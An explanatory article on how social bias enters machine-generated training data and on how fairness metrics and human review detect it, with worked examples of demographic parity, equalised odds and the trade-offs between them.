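# Fairness metrics and human review as checks on machine-generated training data: how well they work

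## What is machine-generated training data, and where can bias enter it?

Machine-generated training data, also called synthetic data, is text, records or labels that one model (the generator) produces and developers use to train another (the student). It is cheap and quick to make, and it can replace material that is scarce or private, such as medical records. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts from 14 US organisations and found generators in use at nearly every stage of building a model.

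Generators learned from human writing and reproduce many of its social biases. A student trained on their output can pick up these biases, sometimes in stronger form. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this bias inheritance in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. To guard against it, developers commonly compute fairness metrics, which compare how the data represents or treats different groups, and have people read some of the data.

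### How much training data do models write?

Laboratories usually report the amount of synthetic text they generate in tokens, the word fragments in which developers count text. Arcee AI, an American company, and its partners generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 20-trillion-token mix behind their model Trinity Large, according to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. Most of the synthetic text was web text that a model had rephrased, and the training run used 17 trillion tokens of the mix. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA also rewrote web text, using one of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models to produce 2.1 trillion new tokens from pages in 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

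Some training corpora are entirely machine-generated. *It's All Training* (2026) presents one called SYNTH, which was generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. More often, the share of generated data is hard to work out. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives only a combined share for filtered and synthetic web text, about 49% of the first phase of pretraining and 38% of the second. For fine-tuning, the next stage, NVIDIA's model card (2026) lists synthetic code, mathematics, science and general-knowledge data.

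Outsiders know less about the best-known commercial models. A California law requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data but not how much, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The news outlet PYMNTS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both list synthetic data in their filings under that law, but only as a general category. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that neither company identifies specific datasets.

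### A small example, and four kinds of bias

Suppose a team wants a model that reads a short biography and identifies the person's profession. The team has only 1,000 real biographies of nurses and engineers, which is too few, so it uses a generator to produce 1,000 more, half for each profession. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 3,600 training biographies and six professions, including nurse and software engineer.

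The new biographies could be biased in four ways:

- Too few examples of a group. Of the 500 nurses, 15 are men.
- Stereotyped description. Men and women are equally common, but the women are "warm" and "devoted" while the men "lead" and "solve".
- Labels that are wrong more often for one group. A male nurse's biography carries the label "engineer" more often than a female nurse's does.
- A narrowed range of views. Every nurse felt a calling in childhood and loves the work. Nobody came to it at forty for the steady pay, and nobody is thinking of quitting.

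A dataset can have one of these biases without the others, and correcting one may not correct the rest. For example, adding male nurses to a dataset does not correct bias in the adjectives it uses.

### From seeds to student, step by step

The team begins with a prompt and seeds, which are examples for the generator to imitate. Kapania and colleagues' interviewees most often had the generator write variations on hand-picked seeds. Others gave it templates to fill in or a persona to adopt. If nine of the team's ten nurse seeds are women, the generator will probably keep roughly to that pattern. Seeds taken from the web are not neutral either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an active minority of users produces most web content, and that Western, educated and rich people are over-represented among them. Some ways of writing barely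 appear at all. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They found it in only 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, a widely used corpus.

A single seed example can also badly skew the generated data. One of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees wanted prompts from many cultural identities to test a model's safety, but found that "all the responses were about tacos". The pipeline had been inserting one example that mentioned Mexican food, and that example overrode the other instructions.

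The generator then brings its own associations into the text, even when the seeds are balanced. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), the open model Apertus-8B completed a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become. It tended towards "nurse" and "teacher" when the graduate had a woman's name, and towards "soccer player" and "musician" when the graduate had a man's name. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), models asked in Persian or English to supply names for people in various professions gave almost no women's names for "engineer".

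Generators don't always put men in the engineering jobs. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for story openings about characters in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers' later tuning overshot, since GPT-2 XL, an older model without such tuning, made 82% of its protagonists men. Yet for all ten models, the ranking of occupations by share of men matched people's ratings of how male each job seems more closely than it matched US labour statistics. So the tuned models write many more women overall, but the jobs that people think of as male still tend to have the highest shares of men. All of these tests examine what models write, not datasets that anyone trained on, but the same models serve as generators. The results suggest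 that our team has to count who appears in its own data, because it cannot guess which way the data will lean.

The wording of the prompt can also introduce bias. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays about women and men. Under a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5% of the essays about women gave them a stereotypically female occupation. A neutral prompt removed most of the difference between the sexes, but it did so by pushing everyone towards the same male-coded default. This is the narrowed range from the list above, and comparing women with men would barely reveal it. Personas have a related weakness. One interviewee told Kapania and colleagues that text written "as" a marginalised group "almost feels like a caricature", because models have learned much more from writing about such groups than from writing by them.

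Labels also come from the generator. If the team asks for "a biography of a nurse", the label is part of the request and is usually right. If the team has a model label existing biographies, errors can be more common for some groups than for others. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested this on real biographies with names and gendered pronouns removed, inserting each of 470 first names in turn. With the rest of the text unchanged, models named the occupation correctly more often when the name's perceived gender matched the stereotype for that occupation.

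An automatic filter then discards what looks faulty. It may be a list of banned words, a classifier for toxic or low-quality text, or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores examples. These filters can remove a good deal: one extra pass by a model-based quality filter cut about 10.6% of the tokens from one dataset in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. What matters for fairness is whose text goes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples of web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed:

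| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Banned-word list (the harsher of two) | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The word list most often matched sexual terms, including "sex". Such a list could remove the biography of a nurse who gives safe-sex advice and keep every engineer's. Quality filters removed more text about men. They were also poor at removing harmful text, and the Wikipedia-based filter kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged. In a study of dialect by Deas and colleagues, 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. Both studies filtered web text rather than generated biographies, but developers apply the same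 types of filter to generated data. Using an LLM as a judge can add another problem because it may share the generator's blind spots. One person interviewed by Kapania and colleagues described a team that accepted or rejected examples based on the generator's own confidence in them, and acknowledged that this was circular.

People may look at what is left. Their judgement can remove bias, but it can also let bias through or add some, because reviewers differ about what a stereotype is. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with training in linguistics, to rate web texts. The reviewers agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect, with a kappa of 0.747 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed no better than chance on whether a text was stereotypical or harmful, with a kappa of −0.021. If our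 team gives each biography to one person, whether a nurse's biography is judged stereotyped may depend on who reads it.

Then comes training. Li and colleagues write the real data as D₀, the generated data as Dₐ and the combined set as D = D₀ ∪ Dₐ. They vary the share of generated data,

γ = |Dₐ| / |D|,

from 0 to 50%. Our team, with 1,000 biographies of each sort, sits at the top of that range. They call γ the "bias ratio", which is a little misleading, because it measures how much of the data a model wrote and not how biased the writing is. A carefully balanced set and a careless one can have the same γ. In their experiments the added data raised the student's accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's.

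The last step before release is testing, and a poor test can hide problems from any earlier step. If the test has 100 engineers and only five are women, a student model that misclassifies all five women but no men still scores 95%. Li and colleagues avoided this by testing on 300 real biographies per profession, half of them women's. Tests that a model writes or scores can also miss bias. Some of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees used the same or similar models to make training and test data and to grade the answers, a practice the researchers call chaining. A bias shared by all of these models would then look normal at every stage.

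Finally, the student may itself become a generator. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean team produced new synthetic data for its model partly with its own in-house models. Li and colleagues found that bias grew over repeated rounds of this kind. Generated text also moves between companies: the English web text for A.X K2 came mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC v2.1, which includes the pages that a Qwen model rephrased. Patterns in a Chinese model's writing can therefore reach a Korean model through an American dataset, and the Korean team would have trouble detecting them if it inspected only the data it generated itself.

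### Two safeguards and three yardsticks

A fairness metric is a number that compares how groups are represented, described or treated. The groups differ in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or religion. A data-level metric, such as the share of women among the 500 generated engineers, uses only the dataset and can be computed before any student is trained. A downstream metric, such as the gap between the student's accuracy on male and on female nurses, measures the student's behaviour, preferably on real test data. Fairness metrics are better established for tabular data than for text. The overview of measures in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists five fairness metrics for tabular data and none for text.

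In human review, people read generated examples. The full form is human-in-the-loop review, in which they accept, edit or reject examples before training. Judging by Kapania and colleagues' interviews, spot checks are much more common. In a spot check, someone scrolls through a small sample, often chosen without a fixed rule, and asks whether it makes sense.

Fairness metrics and human review can be compared on resources, coverage and detection. Resources are the money, time and expertise a check takes. Coverage is the share of examples it can examine and the range of problems it can look for. Detection is how many of the problems in those examples it catches; a reviewer's detection rate is the share of the faulty examples they review that they flag. For example, counting women and men covers all 1,000 biographies but checks for only one kind of problem, while a reader can in principle notice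 any kind but only gets to a few biographies.

The share of biased items that a reviewer catches depends on the share of the dataset they read multiplied by the share of biased items they recognize. If 40 of the 1,000 generated biographies contain a stereotype, a reviewer who reads 50 at random will see two of the 40 on average. If they flag 60% of the stereotyped biographies they see, they will flag an average of 1.2, or 3% of the total. This is close to useless for cleaning the dataset, but it works better as a warning, since the reviewer has about a 70% chance of flagging at least one, which may be enough to make the team revisit its prompt.

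## What happens to a model trained on biased generated data?

A student model trained on biased generated data usually treats groups differently afterwards, though not always in the expected direction. Early results were mixed. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) examined how students passively inherit traits, including social bias, from other models' text. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), researchers gradually replaced real training images with generated ones, and some demographic biases rose while others fell. Li and colleagues ran a much broader experiment on text, from which our team borrowed its biographies of nurses and engineers.

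### Six types of bias and ten tasks

Li and colleagues used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as both generator and student. They requested biographies in six ways, each meant to bring out a different type of bias:

| Type of bias | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female (or male) professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of someone of a stated age, sex and culture |
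| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone with a given name, such as João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman do the same job in the same place: describe the outstanding one |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same choice, with both people's ages and cultures added |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same choice between two names |

A seventh, neutral prompt gave only the profession. For cultural bias, the model answered opinion-survey questions as someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, or guessed which of two people would agree more with a statement.

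The students then trained on mixtures in which generated text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the data. Three of the ten test tasks concerned gender: naming a person's profession, recommending a salary and choosing whom to hire. The other seven concerned culture and consisted of six text classification tasks and one story-writing task.

Because the biased text was also the machine-written text, the results can't fully separate the harm done by bias from the harm done by synthetic text in general.

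### Biographies, salaries and hiring

Accuracy rose slightly on men's biographies and fell slightly on women's with every type of bias and at every share. It stayed between roughly 80% and 82% for men and between 84.5% and 87% for women. The test set had 900 women's biographies, so a drop of two points means 18 more mistakes.

Li and colleagues' student model started out more accurate on women's biographies than on men's, so the gap narrowed as its accuracy on women's biographies fell, although the paper describes the gap as widening. A team that tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

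The student model recommended an annual salary for each person based on a real biography. Training on generated data raised the recommendations for both sexes, but it widened the gap by raising men's more under every type of bias except the contrastive implicit one. Men's average recommendations ranged from about $115,000 to $135,000, and women's from about $100,000 to $115,000. The men and women in the biographies had different careers, which may explain part of the initial gap but not why it grew.

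In the hiring task, the student chose from eight names, one man's and one woman's from each culture, all described as similarly qualified. It came to choose Spanish names more often, with a larger increase for men's names than women's, and Arabic names less often. The neutral prompt led to the largest disparities, although it mentioned neither sex nor culture. So biographies that a team would probably check for gender balance also changed how the student treated candidates with Arabic names.

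Other models shifted in different directions. Four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved much like Llama, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A distilled DeepSeek model shifted the opposite way, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in a larger test with 89,600 biographies, half of them generated. After training, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. It also chose women more often in hiring, though it had already chosen them about three-quarters of the time or more. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's earlier tuning for fairness is responsible. If so, the generated data strengthened a tendency the model already had, and a team would need to know its own model's existing bias before it could guess which group the training would disadvantage.

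### Where generated data helped

On some of the cultural tasks, a modest amount of generated data improved the student. Li and colleagues divided these tasks into two groups. Detecting spam, vulgarity, offensive language and hate speech counted as only indirectly related to bias. Detecting misogyny, homophobia, social bias and insults counted as directly related. (The line is debatable, since hate speech usually targets a group.)

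On the indirectly related tasks, scores generally rose for all four cultures when 10% or 20% of the data was generated, and for Spanish they rose even at 50%. On the directly related tasks, scores fell even when the share of generated data was small, and they kept falling as it grew. This may be because the extra data gives the student useful practice with a culture's material, while the stereotypes it absorbs do little damage to spam detection but more to stereotype detection. A team that tested its student only on spam could easily conclude that its generated data was harmless.

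Results for story writing were also mixed. At shares of 20% and 50%, the student used noticeably more negative adjectives for characters with Arabic names but fewer for characters with Spanish names.

### Three suspected causes and three partial remedies

Li and colleagues propose three explanations, which they present as conjectures:

- **The model's values differ from people's.** Llama's answers in the role of someone from a given culture often differed from those of real survey respondents, more so for Arabic and Chinese roles than for Portuguese and Spanish ones.
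- **The generated groups are uneven.** Under the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more women than men in five of the six professions, software engineering included. Architecture was the exception.
- **Generated text differs from real text overall.** In most cases the two formed visibly different clusters in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents text internally.

The second explanation fits the results poorly. If the number of women explained them, a surplus of women should have improved the student's accuracy on women's biographies, but that accuracy fell. The problem may be how Llama described the women, which counting them would not reveal.

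Each remedy targets one of these suspected causes. The simplest is to start every generated text with a warning that it may contain bias. This worked best for classifying biographies, and less well for hiring and cultural questions, where the student model has to infer what the bias is. With small amounts of one contrastive type, the warning may even have made the student more sensitive to the contrast between the groups.

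The second remedy masks names and cultural labels and replaces "he" and "she" with "they". It helped somewhat when the bias was explicit and the share of generated data was low. But it leaves in words like "warm" and "devoted" that describe a nurse, and the student model can still learn the bias from them.

The third adds a penalty during training whenever generated and real texts have different average embeddings:

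L = (average embedding of real text − average embedding of generated text)²

This remedy was the best of the three for salaries and hiring, but when half the data was generated, it did not fully undo the harm from some types of bias. The formula is limited because two datasets can have the same average and still describe women very differently. None of the remedies worked particularly well for one type of cultural bias, where the questions were nearly identical and only the answers varied. Li and colleagues conclude that fixes during training are not enough for subtle bias, and that developers must also take care in how they generate the data.

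### Does the bias grow with each round?

Li and colleagues tested repeated training over five rounds, each using equal amounts of newly sampled real biographies and generated ones. Recommended salaries rose by a few thousand dollars for men and fell slightly for women. Accuracy declined for both sexes, so repeated training eventually harmed men too, although they had gained at first.

A model's bias can grow when the users it serves poorly leave. Suppose a writing assistant serves right-leaning users better than left-leaning ones. Some left-leaning users leave, the company collects fewer prompts from them, and the next model learns even less about what they want. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with news articles in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Self-consuming" means that the model trains on its own output, and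 "performative" means that its performance changes the data it later receives.

They had a model continue the openings of real articles, trained the next model on the results and repeated this for three rounds. Over that time they cut the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22%. The schedule was fixed in advance, so no actual readers were reacting to anything. A classifier then measured what share of the model's continuations leaned right on a balanced test set, where an unbiased model should score about 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 0.559:

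| How each round began | After three rounds on real text | After three rounds on generated text |
|---|---|---|
| From the previous round's model | 0.598 | 0.714 |
| From the original model | 0.609 | 0.649 |

The real text lost left-leaning articles on the same schedule, so most of the growth in the top row must come from the model's own writing. A control run with an older model, Llama-2-7B, supports this. Its score rose from 0.580 to 0.740 when the share of left-leaning articles shrank, and to 0.746 when the share stayed at 40%. Wang and colleagues conclude that user feedback speeds up the growth of bias, but the departing readers made no visible difference in this comparison.

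The other tasks didn't involve demographic groups either. In one, the "disadvantaged" group was hard maths problems and the "advantaged" group was easy ones. The gap in accuracy between them shrank over the rounds, but only because the model got worse at maths overall.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies it had generated for 28 professions. Their main measure compares the model's true positive rates for men and women, such as the shares of male and female nurses it correctly identifies as nurses. It combines the squared differences for all the professions into one number, where higher values mean larger gaps.

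When each generated biography started with the first 30 tokens of a real one, this number rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds. When the prompt instead contained three complete real biographies as examples, the number rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. Accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72% in the meantime, so the model had hardly recovered.

Perplexity, a common measure of language quality that is lower when a model finds text easier to predict, did not reveal the problem. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the runs that started from real openings, but Proskurina and colleagues computed it on each round's own training text, which was probably becoming more predictable. The decline was clearer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score fell from 42% to 32% in the same runs, and to 25% with complete examples, which is what guessing would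 give. However, after one round from real openings, the MMLU score had barely moved, while the gender measure had already risen from 13.2 to 15.8.

Bias does not always grow when models are trained on generated data. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. When the training data consisted of ordinary documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Mostly it held steady or faded, and when it did grow, the models tended to become incoherent. Stereotypes about women or Arabs may fade less easily than these planted traits, because a model learns them from a vast amount of human text. *Equilibrium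 Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) reports that one measure of gender bias settled at a similar level whether it started high or low.

The training method also matters. Roe and colleagues did see traits grow reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Wang and colleagues also tried DPO but found no growth in political lean. How each team chose the preferred response helps explain the difference. Roe and colleagues always preferred the latest model's response to the original model's, which rewards whatever has changed. The growth largely disappeared when they restarted from the original model each round. Wang and colleagues preferred whichever response was better written, which gives a political lean no particular advantage.

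Restarting from the original model also slowed the growth of the lean in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, as the table shows. Keeping the earlier real and generated data in the training set slowed it too, but did not return the lean to its starting level.

### How much skew in the examples reaches the output?

In all of these experiments, the model added bias of its own. A generator can also copy bias from the examples in its prompt. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) measured how closely it does so in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*. They gave four open models between 20 and 100 example records, such as census entries, and had each model generate 5,000 new ones. They edited the examples to control exactly how skewed the prompt was.

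The skew in the output rose in a nearly straight line with the skew in the examples, and more steeply when the prompt contained more examples. Recasens and colleagues think of the output as a blend of the model's default and the examples. In simplified form:

share in output ≈ (1 − α) × model's default share + α × share in examples

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the number of examples. Suppose our team's generator makes 4% of nurses men by default, and 30% of the nurses in the prompt are men. With α = 0.5, 17% of the nurses in the output would be men, and with α = 0.9, about 27% would be. These figures are illustrative; Recasens and colleagues did not estimate α. A long prompt therefore helps if the examples are balanced and does harm if they aren't.

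Balancing the number of men and women did not prevent bias in the generated data. When Recasens and colleagues told the models to generate equal numbers of each, but gave the women in the examples high incomes more often, the generated women also had high incomes more often. The models copied this pattern even without instructions to imitate the examples.

To test whether a model picks up the bias in generated data, Recasens and colleagues trained conventional classifiers on the generated records and tested them on real ones. In the experiments below, a growing number of the 80 examples linked one group to a particular label, either Black defendants to reoffending or married American women to high income. The gap is the percentage-point difference between how often that group and everyone else received the label.

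| Generator and task | Skewed examples (of 80) | Gap in generated data | Gap in classifier's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, reoffending | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| | 24 | 38 | 27 |
| | 48 | 43 | 35 |
| Qwen-70B, income | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| | 24 | 35 | 15 |
| | 48 | 36 | 11 |

The classifier learned most of the skew in the first case, but in the second the classifier's predictions hardly changed even though the gap in the data more than tripled. Overall performance stayed roughly the same in both cases, so a team that checked only performance would have missed both problems.

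Removing examples until the groups in the prompt had nearly equal rates of the label helped, but not on every measure. For Qwen-70B and income, with 24 skewed examples, it reduced the classifier's gap between groups from 12 points to 1, but the gap in how often the classifier correctly identified people with high incomes grew from 9 points to 36.

### Which harms show in the data?

A team can find uneven group sizes and label rates before training if it compares the right groups. Recasens and colleagues built prompts in which Black women and white men had high incomes while white women and Black men did not. The models reproduced this pattern. It largely cancels out when all women are compared with all men, or all Black people with all white people, so a team has to count by sex and race together to find it. This is harder for biographies than for census records, because the team first has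 to work out each person's sex and race from the text.

Bias that grows over several rounds can also show in the generated data. Wang and colleagues measured the articles their models had generated for training and found that the political lean increased every round. A team that saves each round's dataset can make the same comparison without training anything.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, prompts that gave only a person's name were among the most harmful, along with the explicit contrasts between men and women. Any single biography of a João or a María may have nothing wrong with it. They note that this sort of bias often becomes visible only across the whole dataset, so someone reading biographies one at a time is less likely to notice it.

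Other harms appear only after a student model is trained. Llama's neutral biographies contain a surplus of women, yet a student trained on them does not do well on women. Our team also couldn't have predicted from a count of men and women that the same biographies would lead to Arab candidates losing jobs. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. To catch such harms, the team has to test the student on real people's biographies and look at each group's results separately, since a shrinking gap between groups can mean that everyone is doing worse.

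## How do fairness metrics audit a generated dataset?

Most fairness metrics are simple to calculate, but their inputs are harder to get. Depending on the metric, the team needs to know each person's group, the correct answer for each person, or how a student model trained on the dataset behaves.

Suppose our team is building a model to screen job applications. A generator writes profiles of 1,000 applicants, 600 men and 400 women, and labels each one "hire" or "reject". The screening model will learn from these labels. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the generator's label is "hire", and Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified.

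### Group sizes and hiring rates

The simplest metric is a representation count, which measures each group's share of the dataset and requires only group labels. Our applicants are 60% men and 40% women. Whether that is a problem depends on the target, which could be an even split, the make-up of the profession or that of the people likely to apply.

Real data can be a poor target for a generated dataset to match. German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants that fairness researchers often use, has 548 single men and no single women, so a faithful copy would have no single women either. Voria, Scala and colleagues, in *Fair and Square?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write nine imitations of it, and each included between 3 and 249 single women.

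Demographic parity compares outcomes. It holds when every group receives the favourable label at the same rate, and teams report departures from it as a difference or a ratio:

parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

parity ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) / P(Ŷ = 1 | man)

The generator labels 300 of the 600 men "hire" (50%) and 140 of the 400 women (35%). The difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.70.

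A common warning threshold for the ratio is 0.8, which comes from US employment guidelines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Our dataset would need 20 more women with a "hire" label to reach that threshold. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency that enforces that law plans to drop them. Employers still can't simply stop monitoring their hiring tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The four-fifths rule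 is about selecting real applicants, so for training data it is only a rule of thumb.

The ratio and the difference can also give conflicting results. Rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 0.5, which fails the four-fifths test, but differ by only one percentage point. Rates of 98% and 80% pass the test but differ by 18 points. Reporting both measures, along with the rates themselves, is safer.

### Error rates

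A gap in hiring rates doesn't show whether the generator treated equally qualified people differently. To find out, the team needs correct answers. Suppose it goes through the profiles and judges 320 of the men and 160 of the women to be qualified. It can then check for equalised odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalised odds allows the label to depend on a person's group only through the correct answer:

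P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the shares of qualified applicants who get a "hire" label. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the shares of unqualified applicants who get one.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 15 points |
| True positive rate | 256 of 320 (80%) | 120 of 160 (75%) | 5 points |
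| False positive rate | 44 of 280 (15.7%) | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | 7.4 points |

The generator accepts qualified women slightly less often than qualified men, and it accepts unqualified men almost twice as often as unqualified women. A team that checked only equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that compares true positive rates, would miss the second gap. The average odds difference, another common summary, is the mean of the two gaps, here 6.2 points. It can be zero even when both gaps are large, if they have opposite signs.

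Both error gaps are much smaller than the 15-point gap in hiring rates because 53% of the men but only 40% of the women are qualified. If the generator had labelled every applicant correctly, the hiring rates would have been 53% and 40%, a ratio of 0.75, and the dataset would still have failed the four-fifths test.

The generator invented these applicants, so a team can't accept the difference in qualifications as a fact about who applied, as it might with real ones. If the generator gave the women shorter careers and weaker degrees, that difference is itself a bias in the data. Demographic parity can detect it, but equalised odds cannot, because it only compares people with the same Y. If the generator supplies both the label and Y, the "correct" answer, equalised odds measures little more than whether its outputs are consistent.

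### Why the metrics conflict

Our team can't fix this dataset by making everything equal. A group's hiring rate depends on its base rate, the share of its members who are qualified:

hiring rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × base rate

If both sexes had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 15%, equalised odds would hold exactly, but their hiring rates would still differ by 8.7 points, which is 0.65 times the 13.3-point difference in base rates. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which would make the labels unrelated to qualifications.

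Forcing parity instead makes the true positive rates less equal. To hire half the women, the team has to change 60 labels from "reject" to "hire". Only 40 of the women labeled "reject" are qualified, so at least 20 of the changes go to unqualified women. The true positive rate rises to 100% for women but stays at 80% for men, which turns a 5-point gap against women into a 20-point gap against men.

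A similar conflict came up in a well-known dispute about criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second. Her equation links the false positive rate to the base rate p and to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive labels that are correct:

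false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, their true positive and false positive rates can't both be equal. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPV for both groups would have to differ in at least one of those rates.

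Our generated applicants fit the same pattern. A "hire" label is correct for 85.3% of the men who receive it and 85.7% of the women, so the team could truthfully report that the labels are equally reliable for both sexes. If 85.3% of "hire" labels are correct and the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate of 15.7% for men and 9.2% for women.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a broader version for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

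- Among people in each group who get a score of, say, 70%, about 70% really are positive cases.
- Positive cases get the same average score in both groups.
- Negative cases get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it also applies to scores assigned by human reviewers.

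A team therefore has to choose which metric matters most for its purpose, ideally before it sees the results. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend any one definition.

Our team can choose the base rates in its generated data, which was not possible with COMPAS. It could order 300 qualified and 300 unqualified men, and 200 qualified and 200 unqualified women. Both groups would then have a base rate of 50%, and the metrics would no longer conflict within the dataset. If the base rates differ among real applicants, though, the conflict will return when the student screens them.

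### How precise is a measured gap?

When a team counts every profile in a dataset, the gap it finds in that dataset is exact. It becomes an estimate when the team audits only a sample, or when it wants to know how the generator will behave in the next batch. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates, p₁ in a group of n₁ people and p₂ in a group of n₂, is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

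With 900 men, 100 women and hiring rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 10 points either way. A measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 10 points in favour of either sex. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 women. Adding a million men would barely reduce the margin, while having 500 of each sex would reduce it to about 6 points.

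For our 600 men and 400 women, the 15-point gap in hiring rates has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of 8 points because it is based on only 480 qualified applicants, so the team can't distinguish it from zero. Margins are even wider for small groups. Among the 15 male nurses in our earlier biography example, any rate near 50% is uncertain by about 25 points, and splitting them by race or age would add more uncertainty.

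The formula also assumes that the records are independent, which generated records often aren't. Voria and colleagues ran each prompt three times. With the same prompt and no examples, GPT-4o's imitations of German Credit contained 43, 201 and 249 single women out of roughly 1,000 applicants each. If the model had drawn each applicant independently, the count would normally have varied by only about 25 either way. An estimate from a single large batch can therefore be precise for that batch but misleading about the generator. Several smaller batches are a better guide to the generator's future output.

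### Swapping names and pronouns

A counterfactual test changes a person's apparent group and leaves everything else alone. The team takes a profile x, makes a copy x′ in which "Maria" has become "Mark" and "she" has become "he", and gives both to the model that assigns the labels. The score is the average size of the change:

flip score = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f is the model's label or its estimated probability of "hire". The test works without correct answers but requires a model to query, either the one that labelled the data or a trained student model.

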